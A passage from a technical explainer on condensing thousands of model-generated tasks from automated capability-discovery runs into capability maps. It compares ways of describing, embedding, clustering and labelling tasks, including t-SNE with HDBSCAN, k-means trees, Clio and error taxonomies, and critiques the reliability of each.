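# Condensing thousands of auto-generated tasks into human-readable capability maps

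## What a discovery run leaves behind and what a capability map is

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a great deal of text and then answers written requests. Its developers do not build in its abilities one by one, so they or others have to test what it can and cannot do after training. The usual test is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, which people write by hand and give to many models. Benchmarks make models comparable, but they take a lot of work to write and cover only what their authors thought to include.

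In automated capability discovery, one language model, the scientist, invents tasks and organises their scoring, and another, the subject, attempts them. The same model can play both roles. The procedure can run unsupervised for thousands of rounds, producing more tasks and answers than almost anyone will read. A capability map condenses them into a list of named kinds of task, with the subject's success rate at each.

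For example, in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, explore its own capabilities. They published the prompts, code, discovered tasks and finished report.

### How a run works

The run starts with an archive of stored tasks that holds only a few trivial entries. In each round, the scientist receives the code of an earlier task that the subject solved, summaries of some others, and a request for something new and interesting. It replies with a task family, which is a small set of problems of one kind, with instructions for the subject and a scoring rule, all written as a short Python program. Each family in this run has two problems. Lu and colleagues count and group families, so a "task" in their totals is a whole family.

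The subject then attempts the problems, reasoning in writing before it answers. The scientist receives the result and can revise the family over up to five rounds to fix faulty code, clarify an ambiguous instruction or adjust the difficulty. If a problem has a single right answer, the program checks the reply itself. For tasks without one, such as writing a short story, it calls a judge model, also GPT-4o. The judge receives the instructions, the reply and any further criteria (such as a 200-word minimum) and returns a yes or a no. There is no partial credit. The subject gets five attempts, and the threshold for success is 60%.

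New tasks must pass a novelty filter to stay in the archive. Software finds the five existing tasks most similar to the new one, and GPT-4o judges whether the new task is different enough to keep. GPT-4o may consider the subject area, the difficulty, the capability tested and whether the subject model succeeded. A fiftieth recipe task will probably fail the filter however often real users want recipes, so the archive is not a sample of what people ask of a model. A success rate over the archive therefore gives unusual requests more weight than they have in ordinary use.

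### One record, field by field

The simplest entry is "Hello World", one of the trivial tasks that seed the archive. The table shows the six fields that software later uses to compare tasks.

| Field | Content for "Hello World" | Where it comes from in a discovered task |
|---|---|---|
| Name | hello_world | The scientist |
| Description | return a greeting string | The scientist |
| Capability being measured | basic string manipulation | The scientist |
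| Estimated human difficulty | A number from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult); no published value | The scientist's guess |
| Example instruction | Please repeat the following message exactly as it is: 'Hello, world!' | The task's program |
| Outcome | Whether the subject succeeded; no published value | The scoring of the subject's attempts |

The program behind these fields holds the two messages ("Hello, world!" and "Greetings, universe!") and a one-line scoring rule, which trims blank space from both ends of the reply and checks that the rest matches the message exactly. The instruction prints the message inside quotation marks, but the rule checks for the message without them, so a subject that copied the marks as well would score zero.

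Such a failure would be recorded as a failure of "basic string manipulation", although it might only show that the subject took the word "exactly" too literally. Only the last of the six fields reports what the subject did. The others describe the task, mostly in the scientist's own words. The capability's name is a claim about what the task tests, and the scoring doesn't verify that claim.

### Size, cost and age

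Lu and colleagues ran the loop for 5,000 proposals. The filter passed 1,330 of them, about 27%, and the published table sorts these into 25 rows. The run cost $450, which they give as roughly ten cents per proposal, or about 34 cents per task kept. It ended because it had reached its preset length. About a fifth of new proposals were still passing the filter at that point, so 1,330 is a poor measure of how many distinct things GPT-4o could do.

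They also ran other pairs of models. With GPT-4o as the scientist and the much smaller Llama3-8B as the subject, the archive reached 1,395 tasks. With Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from Anthropic, as the scientist and GPT-4o as the subject, 2,873 tasks passed the filter, at about one and a half times the cost. Many of them concerned topics such as quantum biology and invented languages. This archive was more than twice as large as the one from the first run, and its contents looked quite different. Both runs had the same subject, so an archive's size and contents depend partly on which model is the scientist.

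The scores are out of date. The project's instructions specify the May 2024 version of GPT-4o (reproduced in a research software directory, Ecosyste.ms' *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*), and far stronger models have appeared since. Nobody seems to have published a full rerun on a 2026 frontier model, though two projects from that year come close in different ways.

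*Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, 2026) keeps the scientist, the archive and the novelty filter, but uses the tasks to breed new models by merging small open ones from the Qwen and DeepSeek families. The result is a population of models rather than a map of one model's capabilities. The scientist must also attempt its own task first, and the system removes any task that no model in the population can solve. Requiring the attempt would help a map-maker too. Removing unsolved tasks is riskier for that purpose, because such a task may be broken or may reveal a weakness that the map ought to show.

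*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is closer in aim. The system searches for questions that a model gets wrong and sorts the errors into named failure modes, meaning recurring patterns of error with a common cause. It starts from existing benchmark questions and uses only questions with checkable answers. The twelve models tested include Grok-4.1-fast, Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-4o-mini, which date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-4o-mini failed 65% of the questions developed from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Because the search targets failures, that figure doesn't estimate how often the model errs in general and isn't comparable with a success rate from a discovery run.

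### From archive to map

To group similar tasks, software first measures their similarity using embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar content have lists that are close together. Lu and colleagues feed the six fields of each record to an OpenAI embedding model. In a small test, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025, *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*) used the same model to turn descriptions of 20 mathematical skills from five areas into lists of 512 numbers. Skills from the same area were close together, which is some evidence that the method works where the areas are already clear.

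A group, or cluster, is a set of tasks that an algorithm or model has put together as similar. Leftover tasks are those the method could not place. A label is a group's short name. In the GPT-4o run, the model wrote the labels, with a limit of ten words.

A taxonomy is a set of named categories, often in levels, with a rule for what belongs in each. It can be derived from the groups afterwards or set beforehand. Afkanpour and colleagues had a model first divide mathematics into 10 areas and 78 capabilities, then write 8,529 problems. Each capability has between 80 and 120 problems, compared with two per task family in the GPT-4o run, so a score for a single capability is much more reliable. But the scientist can find only what fits the categories it began with. A discovery run may turn up something that nobody had a category for, though it gathers little evidence on each task.

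A capability map, then, is the set of named groups, or the taxonomy, together with the subject's performance in each. Three of the 25 rows for GPT-4o look like this:

| Label | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue generation, emotional intelligence, and social interaction scenarios | 61 | 100.0% |
| Puzzle-solving and creation involving logic, language, and geometry | 104 | 70.2% |
| Advanced mathematical reasoning and multi-step problem-solving | 31 | 54.8% |

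In the bottom row, GPT-4o passed 17 of 31 tasks, the lowest rate in the table. One more success would have raised that rate by about three percentage points. A map shows differences between rows that a single overall score would hide, and these can be useful in practice. In the mathematics study, for example, OpenAI's o3-mini scored slightly higher than Claude-3.7-Sonnet in geometry and trigonometry but lower in linear algebra.

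A capability report is a document that a person or model writes from the map. The report for GPT-4o opens with an abstract and an overview, lists surprising capabilities and failures, and then goes through the groups one at a time with sample tasks and answers. GPT-4o invented the tasks, attempted them, and wrote the analysis of the results.

### Who reads a map

Lu and colleagues have developers and safety auditors in mind as readers. Afkanpour and colleagues add people who must choose a model for a particular job, and the list could also include anyone who has to approve, buy or restrict a model. These readers want different things from the same archive.

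A developer wants failures that are specific enough to reproduce. In one task, GPT-4o had to start at 5, add 3, multiply by 2 and subtract 4, and it answered 10 instead of 12. A developer can vary the numbers and add steps to see whether the error persists. The published table, however, includes this task only as part of a percentage, so the map is useful to a developer mainly as an index to the records.

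To judge whether the map is credible, an auditor needs to trace each row back to its evidence: the tasks it summarizes, the scoring rule, whether code or a judge model did the scoring, and what the filter discarded. Public files make this possible in the GPT-4o case. If a report is published without its archive, an auditor can check very little of it.

Decision-makers will often read only the first page, where a map can do the most harm. In the row for legal interpretation and contract drafting, the 100% success rate means that automatic scoring accepted GPT-4o's answers to 41 tasks that GPT-4o had itself invented. GPT-4o concluded in the report that it would be useful for legal research and document preparation, which is a much broader claim. Lu and colleagues found broad agreement between the automatic scores and human raters across the archive, but they still advise using discovery alongside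 existing safety and capability tests, not in place of them. A decision-maker needs a few findings that bear on the decision, each with a statement of how firm it is and whether it has survived a second test.

### The order of the work

Building a map from an archive, or auditing one, takes seven steps. Each step works on the output of the one before, so a poor early choice can affect the final map without leaving an obvious trace.

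1. Describe each task, which means choosing the text that will represent it in every later comparison.
2. Group the tasks by similarity and decide what to do with the leftovers.
3. Name the groups, and write the report that explains them.
4. Score the groups. The verdicts on single answers already exist by this stage; what remains is to turn them into rates and to find out which groups are really weak.
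5. Check the tasks, the verdicts and the groups, with human readers and with repeated runs.
6. Account for losses, from the proposals that the filter rejected to the examples that the report left out.
7. Retest any finding that matters, on fresh problems with a fixed scoring rule, before anyone acts on it.

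## Choosing what describes each task before grouping

Grouping software compares descriptions of tasks, so the choice of description determines whether the map shows topics, skills, causes of error, or failures that several models share.

The instruction for the arithmetic task that GPT-4o failed (5, plus 3, times 2, minus 4) presents the calculation as a sequence of "logical arithmetic puzzles" and writes each operation as a small piece of data, with one field for the operation and another for the number. A map-maker could describe this task by its full text, the skill it requires, a few chosen attributes, the mistake GPT-4o made, or which models fail it, and each description would place it near different tasks.

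### The whole record

Lu and colleagues embed all six fields of the record, including the estimated difficulty and a line on whether the subject succeeded. The instruction is often the longest part, so its wording and subject matter probably influence the embedding most. The arithmetic task could be grouped with the mathematics tasks because of its content, or with the puzzles because it contains the word "puzzles". If it is one of the 14 failures in the mathematics row, moving it to the puzzle row would raise the mathematics success rate from 54.8% to 56.7% and lower the puzzle rate from 70.2% to 69.5%, even though GPT-4o's abilities would not have changed.

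The line about success causes a more serious problem. The map reports a success rate for each group, but the tasks were grouped partly by success. Two arithmetic tasks with identical wording, one solved and one failed, get slightly different embeddings, and the failed one ends up a little closer to other failed tasks.

Suppose two neighbouring groups have 45 tasks each, with 36 successes in each, and ten more tasks lie on the border between them, eight solved and two failed. The success rate is 80% in both groups and on the border. If the outcome line puts the two failures in the first group and the eight successes in the second, the rates become 76.6% and 83.0%, a gap of more than six percentage points that comes entirely from how the tasks were grouped.

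The difficulty estimate may have a weaker effect of the same kind. Subjects tend to fail harder tasks more often, and the scientist sees the subject's results between revisions, so it can adjust its estimate to fit them.

Lu and colleagues had a reason to include the outcome, since the same embeddings serve the novelty filter. A variant that GPT-4o fails may be worth keeping even if the archive already holds a similar task that it solved. But including the outcome distorts the map, though probably only slightly, because one short line barely changes the embedding of a long text. Lu and colleagues do not report a comparison without the outcome. An auditor could make one, since the archive is public and embedding the 1,330 texts again would cost little.

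### The skill without the details

*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes each task by the skill it requires. The method maps existing benchmarks, but this first step would also work on a discovery archive. GPT-4o mini receives a question with its correct solution and writes a phrase naming the specific skill needed. The prompt forbids any context or specifics from the question or solution, and it has separate versions for mathematics, multiple-choice knowledge questions, data-science code and general instructions.

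Zeng and colleagues then add "The model has the following skill or capability" before every phrase and embed the result. They use the same embedding model as Lu and colleagues, so at this step the two methods differ only in the text they embed.

For the arithmetic task, the phrase might be "applying several arithmetic operations in order to a running value". A problem about a bank balance, or about passengers getting on and off a bus, could receive almost the same phrase, so all three would lie close together. The small test by Afkanpour and colleagues, which found that mathematical skills from the same area lay close together, supports this option most directly because it compared descriptions of skills rather than whole tasks.

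The records from the GPT-4o run already contain a capability field, but it is a poor substitute for GPT-4o mini's description. The scientist writes the field while generating the task, and its prompt gives examples as broad as "knowledge", "reasoning" and "creativity". GPT-4o mini works from a finished solution and must be specific. It is not given the subject's answer, so the outcome of the subject's attempt cannot affect the groups.

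However, reducing a task to a skill phrase can remove the reason for a failure. Perhaps GPT-4o would have solved the arithmetic task if the operations had been written in ordinary words. The skill phrase leaves out the format, so the failure would appear on the map as a weakness in arithmetic. The phrase also describes the skill used in the reference solution, but a model may solve the task another way. Many tasks in a discovery run, such as writing a story, have no reference solution, so someone would have to supply one or use the scoring criteria instead.

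### Facets

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude, without staff having to read the conversations. The system describes each conversation by several attributes, called facets. Software computes some of them directly, such as the number of turns, and a model extracts others, such as the language or the task the user wants done. The system groups conversations by embedding only one written facet. Analysts can use the rest to sort and colour the finished groups.

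The question put to the model determines which conversations are grouped together. Asking for a conversation's topic gives it different neighbours from asking about the user's prompting style. In one published example, a user pasted in a multiple-choice question about the American colonists' complaints against England. The model had to state the user's overall request, and it summarised the conversation as answering multiple-choice questions on colonial history. The conversation went into a group for multiple-choice questions on history and politics, and then into a broader group for multiple-choice questions on various subjects, which no longer mentioned history. A question about the topic might have placed the same conversation with essays on the American Revolution.

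The arithmetic task could be grouped by one written facet, such as the operation the subject must perform. Its other facets could be kept for later use: three consecutive steps, operations given as data fields, an answer that code can check, and a failed outcome. This avoids the problem with grouping by the whole record, because the outcome is added to the map only after the groups exist.

Facets can also reveal patterns that cut across groups. In another task from the same run, GPT-4o had to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat". It did the first two but not the third. This task's topic is far from arithmetic, but both tasks have three consecutive steps. A map-maker who recorded the number of steps could check whether, in every group, GPT-4o fails more often on tasks with more steps.

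A complete Clio run costs $48.81 for 100,000 conversations, or about a twentieth of a cent each. The summaries can contain errors, such as one that mentions digital marketing when the user asked for a caption about video marketing. That error probably did no harm, but a similar one could put a task into the wrong group.

### The cause of the failure

A subject can fail a task for reasons that have little to do with what the task is meant to test. Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, therefore start from the wrong answer. An analyst model, in their case OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, receives the question, the wrong answer, a reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It then works through the following steps:

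1. List what a correct answer requires, such as facts, formulas or stages of reasoning.
2. Check the wrong answer against each requirement, with a quotation as evidence.
3. Find the first major error, on the grounds that later steps are likely to go wrong because of it.
4. Write a short summary of that error and a label of a few words.

In the next stage, a model sorts only the labels into categories. The summary and the checklist remain available for examining a single failure.

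Grouping tasks by how the model failed can bring together tasks that a map of skills would put far apart. In one published case, a Gemini model had to find every ordered triple of positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. It found the three possible orderings of 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one as its final answer. In another, a user asked what the drug Tasmar contains, and GPT-4o named the active ingredient and explained its use but listed none of the inactive ingredients. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues use both cases to illustrate incomplete answers, which fall under a category called "Missing Required Element".

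The method needs more than a final answer. In the arithmetic task, an answer of 10 doesn't show which of the three steps went wrong, because the model could have taken 5 + 3 as 7, 8 × 2 as 14, or 16 − 4 as 10. GPT-4o had to reason in writing first, so a discovery run can save that reasoning for an analyst model, although the scoring uses only the final answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues acknowledge this dependence, and when they chose datasets for their general taxonomy of errors, they concentrated on tasks whose answers contain enough content to interpret.

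Their most striking result concerns MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Omni-MATH, three benchmarks with a reputation for demanding reasoning. About 44% of the errors were not mainly reasoning errors. The published counts cover 2,744 errors:

| Category | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning error | 35% |
| Computation error | 22% |
| Incorrect identification | 12% |
| Missing required element | 8% |
| Misread specification | 6% |
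| Counting error | 5% |
| All others | 12% |

The 44% depends on which errors count as reasoning errors. The counts give this figure if incorrect identifications and misread specifications are included and computation errors are not. Including computation errors as well would lower it to about 22%. Including only the two categories with "reasoning" in their names, logical and incomplete reasoning, would raise it to about 62%. Even at 22%, a poor score on these benchmarks is not a clean measure of poor reasoning. The models include GPT-4o and early Gemini versions, so the proportions may differ for current models.

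The labels also depend partly on how the prompt is worded. A second model accepted about 91% of the analyses as correct. But when Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the labels in about a quarter of the pairs named different errors. The rest overlapped or differed mainly in how specific they were. Both results can be true because one failure can have several reasonable explanations. A model that wrongly states that mRNA carries amino acids to the ribosome may lack a fact or may have confused the roles of two molecules.

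The method takes roughly one model call per failure. Building the general taxonomy took about three hours and 7,200 calls for some 7,000 failures. The GPT-4o discovery run would need far fewer calls, since the published success rates imply that only 143 of the 1,330 tasks failed. The other 1,187 would have no description, so a map of failure causes can't show what a model does well.

### Which models fail

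Saban (2026), in *FailureScope*, describes a task mainly by which models pass it and which fail it. Two tasks are similar if the same models fail both, whatever the tasks are about. Saban collected 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks, with results from 18 models, and kept the 1,253 hard tasks that at least one of four recent models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) failed.

Each hard task gets two lists of numbers. One is an embedding of its text. The other has 18 entries, one per model, recording a pass or a fail. Saban scales both lists to length 1 and joins them end to end:

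combined vector = [ α × text vector , (1 − α) × pass/fail vector ]

The weight α runs from 0 (results only) to 1 (text only). Its effect is clearest in the distance between two tasks:

squared distance = α² × (text distance)² + (1 − α)² × (pass/fail distance)²

Saban chose α = 0.1, which gives weights of 0.01 for the text and 0.81 for the pass/fail pattern. A difference in the pass/fail pattern therefore counts 81 times as much as an equal difference in the text, at least before the software compresses the vectors for grouping.

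The next table compares six settings. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when tasks lie close to their own group and far from the nearest other group. "Mixed groups" contain tasks from more than one benchmark.

| α | Description | Unplaced tasks | Mixed groups | Groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Pass/fail only | 20.3% | 81.2% | 16 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | Mostly pass/fail (chosen) | 3.0% | 86.7% | 25 | 0.119 |
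| 0.3 | More pass/fail than text | 23.7% | 78.6% | 14 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | Equal weights | 26.2% | 66.7% | 12 | 0.15 |
| 0.7 | Mostly text | 16.4% | 25.0% | 8 | 0.08 |
| 1.0 | Text only | 45.2% | 40.0% | 15 | 0.09 |

The grouping method left 45.2% of the tasks (about 570) unplaced when it used text alone, compared with only 3.0% (about 40) under the chosen setting. Saban concludes that, for organising failures, knowing which models fail a task is more informative than knowing the task's text.

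The table supports that conclusion only in part. Saban writes that the silhouette score decided the choice of α, but three of the other five settings score higher, and α = 0.3 scores more than twice as high. The chosen setting has the most groups, the most mixing and the fewest unplaced tasks, which may be good reasons to prefer it but are not the stated reason. The share of unplaced tasks rises from 3.0% to 23.7% between α = 0.1 and α = 0.3, which suggests that the result is sensitive to the exact weight. The figures for the chosen setting also come after an extra round of splitting oversized groups, so the comparison is not quite fair if the other settings did not get the same treatment.

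Missing results are another difficulty with the pass/fail description. Twelve of the models had no scores on three of the six benchmarks, and 55.2% of all pass/fail entries were empty. Saban filled each gap with the model's average. Filling the gaps with zeros instead gave 10 groups rather than 25, with a silhouette score of 0.774, so the filling method has a large effect on the map.

Some of the recorded failures are probably not real failures either. At least one of the four recent models failed 98.2% of the tasks from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, compared with 17.7% for HumanEval, which also tests Python. The figure for MMLU was 91.0%. GPT-5.4 failed 96% of a group of questions on business governance, while Llama-3 70B, a much older model, failed 7%. The older model's results came from an archived public leaderboard and GPT-5.4's from separate runs, so the gap seems more likely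 to reflect a difference in scoring than in ability.

MBPP and MMLU supply 946 of the 1,253 hard tasks, so this matters for the whole map. Saban takes groups that combine MMLU questions with MBPP code as evidence of a shared weakness that analysis of a single benchmark would miss, but a shared scoring fault would produce the same groups. Saban's test against shuffled data suggests that the groups are not due to chance alone, but it can't show whether a weakness or a scoring fault caused them.

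A discovery run usually has too few results for this approach. With GPT-4o as the only subject, the arithmetic task's pass/fail description is a single entry, "fail", which 142 other tasks share. Lu and colleagues also gave all 1,330 tasks to Llama3-8B, but two models allow only four pass/fail patterns, compared with more than 260,000 for eighteen models.

### Costs and uses

The table compares what each description would require for the 1,330 tasks of the GPT-4o run.

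| Description | Needed beyond the task record | Extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Whole record | Nothing | None, since the embeddings already exist |
| Skill | A reference solution or scoring criteria | 1,330 short model calls and new embeddings |
| Facets | A well-chosen question | Well under $1 at Clio's rate |
| Cause of failure | The subject's written reasoning; correct answers from other models help | About 143 longer model calls |
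| Pass/fail patterns | Results from many models on every task | 22,610 further task runs for 17 more models |

A skill phrase or one written facet seems the best choice for a first map of a discovery archive, with the outcome added after grouping. Grouping by the whole record is good enough for a quick look at what the archive contains, but an auditor should regroup the tasks without the outcome line before relying on the success rates. Causes of failure are most useful to a developer who already knows which groups are weak and needs to know what to repair.

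Pass/fail patterns make sense mainly for someone who already has results from many models, such as the operator of a public leaderboard. Without those results, whoever builds the first map has to run every model on every task. Tasks from a discovery run are also less suited to this method because the scientist adjusted their difficulty to one subject. Lu and colleagues warn that some of the tasks written for GPT-4o may be far too difficult for Llama3-8B, and tasks that all the added models fail would look alike whatever they test.

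## Grouping the tasks

Once each task has a description, the map-maker has to divide the archive into groups. Because the archive alone doesn't determine the number of groups or their boundaries, every procedure has settings that do, and different settings give different maps. In the GPT-4o run, an algorithm found the groups on a two-dimensional plot. Other projects group the embeddings directly, ask a language model to write the categories, or take the categories from psychology.

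### A flat plot and its dense regions

Lu and colleagues use the t-SNE algorithm to place all 1,330 tasks as points on a flat plot. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, then groups the points in each crowded region.

The aim of t-SNE is to keep neighbours together. It works in four steps:

1. For each task, turn the distances to all other tasks into shares that add up to 1. Close tasks get large shares and distant ones get almost nothing.
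2. Adjust how quickly the shares shrink with distance, separately for each task, so that every task has roughly the same effective number of neighbours. This number is the perplexity.
3. Place the tasks on the plot and compute shares there too, using a formula that lets moderately distant points lie further apart.
4. Move the points little by little until the shares on the plot match the original ones as closely as possible.

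In the first step, the share that task i gives to task j is

share = exp(−d² / 2σ²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all other tasks)

where d is the distance between the two tasks and σ is the width that the second step adjusts for task i.

HDBSCAN then groups the points on the plot. It starts with a linking distance long enough to join all the points into one group, then gradually shortens it so that the group splits. If a piece smaller than the minimum group size separates, HDBSCAN drops its points from the group instead of counting them as a new one. The groups that persist over a long range of distances become the final ones. Points that dropped out before any final group formed around them stay ungrouped, and the software labels them −1. The table gives the published settings, with their effects according to hdbscan's *API Reference* and the t-SNE formula.

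| Setting | Value | What it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (t-SNE) | 50 | Roughly how many neighbours each task has |
| Minimum group size | 16 | How many tasks a group needs to exist at all |
| Minimum samples | 4 | How many points, including itself, a point needs nearby to count as part of a dense region |
| Selection distance | 2 | The distance on the plot below which HDBSCAN merges groups |
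| Selection method | Excess of mass | Prefers the most persistent groups; the alternative, "leaf", gives smaller and more uniform ones |

The minimum group size has the most obvious effect. Under these settings, fifteen closely related failures are too few to get their own row, so they are either left unplaced or included in a broader group. The software's default minimum of 5 would give smaller patterns their own rows, but more rows would have too few tasks for a reliable success rate.

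A perplexity of 50 also works against small groups. Fifteen of the 25 published groups have fewer than 50 tasks, so some of the shares for a task in one of them must go to tasks outside the group. The table's 25 rows add up to 1,330 tasks, so if HDBSCAN left any tasks unplaced, the table counts them in one of those rows.

The number of groups seems to depend heavily on the size of the archive. The run with Llama3-8B as the subject produced 27 groups. The run with Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the scientist had a much larger archive and produced 46. All three runs averaged between 50 and 65 tasks per group, so the 46 groups are weak evidence that Claude Sonnet 3.5 found nearly twice as many kinds of ability.

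### How t-SNE changes distances

Linderman and Steinerberger (2017) proved in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* that t-SNE recovers groups that are well separated in the original data, which is a good reason to use it. However, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) showed in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that groups on the plot don't imply groups in the data, so a map-maker can't use the plot as evidence that the groups exist.

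Their proof relies on the fact that the shares stay the same if every squared distance grows by the same constant C. The top of the fraction in the share formula and every term in the sum below it are multiplied by exp(−C / 2σ²), so the factor cancels. t-SNE therefore has exactly the same set of possible plots.

Suppose an archive has two groups. Tasks in the same group are 1 unit apart and tasks in different groups are 2 units apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 100 to both gives 101 and 104, and the distances become about 10.05 and 10.20. Tasks in different groups are now only 1.5% further apart than tasks in the same group, rather than twice as far apart, but the plot can still show the same two separate clusters.

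This matters for text embeddings because most pairs of points in high-dimensional data tend to be at similar distances. Bergam and colleagues point out that t-SNE is very unstable on such data. When they changed the squared distances between 200 equidistant points by no more than about 1%, t-SNE produced strikingly different plots. They also acknowledge that, because random noise in many dimensions adds a similar amount to every squared distance, a method that ignores this addition may reveal groups that the noise was hiding.

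t-SNE plots can also hide unusual tasks. Bergam and colleagues proved that t-SNE cannot show a point as extremely far from all the others, however remote it is in the data. The method gives every point the same total similarity to other points, which pulls even a remote point towards some neighbours. When they added about 1,100 remote points to a set of 2,225 BBC news articles in five topics, t-SNE placed the added points within the existing groups, with little disruption to the topics. In a set of 5,050 financial transactions, it mixed the 50 fraudulent ones with the rest, while a simpler projection (principal component analysis) kept them mostly apart.

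One of HDBSCAN's main advantages is that it can leave odd points out. Running t-SNE first weakens this, because if t-SNE moves a strange task next to ordinary ones, HDBSCAN can't detect that it was strange. This matters because a discovery run is partly meant to find such tasks.

A t-SNE plot can also hide real groups. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) give examples of real datasets with clear groups that are missing from the plot. Better tuning did not help, because a plot that scores better on t-SNE's objective can show the groups less clearly. They also found that real datasets often violate the assumptions behind the proof that t-SNE recovers groups.

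The strongest practical criticism comes from biology, where researchers use these plots to sort cells by the activity of their genes. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the full data with its 30 nearest neighbours on plots made with t-SNE or UMAP, a related method. The average Jaccard distance between the two lists was above 0.7 (0 means identical and 1 means no overlap), so typically fewer than 14 of the 30 neighbours were the same. The plots also did badly at showing which cell types were close to each other. The correlation between the order of a type's neighbours in the data and on the plot was 0.4 or lower.

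Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024) reply in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room* that these measures are inadequate. They accept that the plots don't preserve distances, but find that they still carry useful biological information when assessed with measures of neighbourhoods and classes, which they consider more suitable.

For capability maps, the overlap of exact neighbour lists is too strict a test, because it does no harm if a mathematics task loses half its nearest neighbours and gains other mathematics tasks in their place. But the reply defends the plot as a rough guide to which tasks belong together, and Lu and colleagues use it for more than that. HDBSCAN uses densities and distances from the plot, including the selection distance of 2, which has no fixed meaning in the original embedding. The 2026 paper *Interactive visualization of metric distortion in nonlinear data embeddings*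 lists lost differences in density and exaggerated differences between groups among the known faults of these plots. The loss of density differences is to be expected, since the second step of t-SNE gives tasks in sparse and crowded regions the same effective number of neighbours.

The broad themes in the GPT-4o map, such as recipes or legal drafting, are probably reliable, but the exact boundaries and any conclusions drawn from the gap between two groups on the plot are not. An auditor can check a boundary with little computation by measuring distances in the full embedding. Running HDBSCAN on the full embedding would group the tasks without relying on the plot, though it may leave many more tasks unplaced because dense regions are rare in high-dimensional space.

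### Splitting the embeddings with k-means

The most common alternative is k-means, which needs no plot. The user chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the embeddings, assigns each task to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average position of its tasks. It repeats the last two steps until the groups barely change. Every task is put in a group, even if it fits none of them.

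The difficulty is choosing k. Zeng and colleagues choose it automatically with the silhouette score. For one task,

s = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the average distance to the other tasks in its own group and b is the average distance to the tasks in the nearest other group. A task alone in its group scores 0.

Suppose the failed arithmetic task from the GPT-4o run is in a group with three other arithmetic tasks, and there are two more groups nearby. The distances here are invented:

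| Group | Distances from the arithmetic task | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (its own group) | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Logic puzzles | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Data analysis | 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.9 |

Here a is 0.4, and b is 0.6 because the puzzles are the nearest other group. The score is (0.6 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.33. If k-means had put the task with the puzzles instead, a and b would swap and the score would be about −0.33. The score for a whole grouping is the average over all tasks.

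The same score measures the size of the t-SNE problem. In the two-group example, adding 100 to the squared distances lowers each task's score from 0.5 to about 0.015.

EvalTree, the method of Zeng and colleagues, builds a tree from these two parts. It runs k-means on all the tasks with every k from 2 to 10, keeps the clustering with the highest silhouette score, and then splits each resulting group the same way. If no clustering of a group scores above zero, the splitting stops there and the group's tasks become its direct children in the tree.

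The procedure needs only a score just above zero to split a group, so it can keep splitting groups that are barely distinct. The best k may also score only slightly higher than the others. Saban's six settings, for example, all scored below 0.3, which is too low to clearly favor one grouping. The top levels of such a tree deserve human review before they become headings in a report.

EvalTree's main advantage is that users don't have to choose a single level of detail. Zeng and colleagues argue that single-level categories tend to be either too broad to diagnose anything or too narrow to give an overview. To test this, they simulated results for a model with ten known weaknesses in mathematics. One was Vieta's formulas, which connect the coefficients of a polynomial to its roots. EvalTree returned a weakness that named the formulas, while a method with a single level of categories returned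 the much broader "Solving linear, polynomial, and quadratic equations, including factoring and roots".

A k-means tree can also take in new tasks without being rebuilt. The software computes the new task's embedding and moves down the tree, choosing the nearest centre at each split. This is convenient if a discovery run continues after the first map is made, although a new kind of task will still go to whichever centre is closest.

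### Letting a model build the upper levels

Very large collections produce too many lowest-level groups to read. Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues apply to conversations, uses k-means to find thousands of base groups. It then builds the higher levels by combining k-means with prompts to a model, ending with a few dozen top categories. One top category covers explaining scientific concepts and academic research, and a group far below it covers cancer immunology.

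EvalTree and Clio both use a model to write names, but only Clio also uses it to help decide what belongs together. This can be useful at the upper levels, where distances between averages of averages mean little and readers mostly want headings that make sense. However, a natural-sounding heading can still combine groups on which the subject performs very differently.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the whole procedure on 19,476 synthetic conversations, which a model generated by working from broad categories to narrow ones and then to individual transcripts. Clio's groups matched the correct broad category in 94% of cases, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that the method recovers clear categories when they exist. It is weaker evidence that the method would work on a discovery archive, where nobody built the tasks from a list of categories and many of them combine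 several subjects.

To protect users' privacy, Clio also discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations. A map-maker adapting Clio for a discovery archive should drop this rule, because the tasks are synthetic and a small group may contain the most interesting failures.

### Categories written by a model

A model can also write the categories without any embeddings. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues do this with the short error labels from their first stage, in four steps:

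1. Generate. The model receives a first batch of labels, with the number of times each occurs, and writes categories with descriptions.
2. Refine. It receives its own categories with a new batch of labels and improves them. This repeats for as many batches as the data needs.
3. Review. It checks the final list for ambiguity and for compliance with the instructions.
4. Assign. It receives the finished categories and sorts all the labels into them, again in batches.

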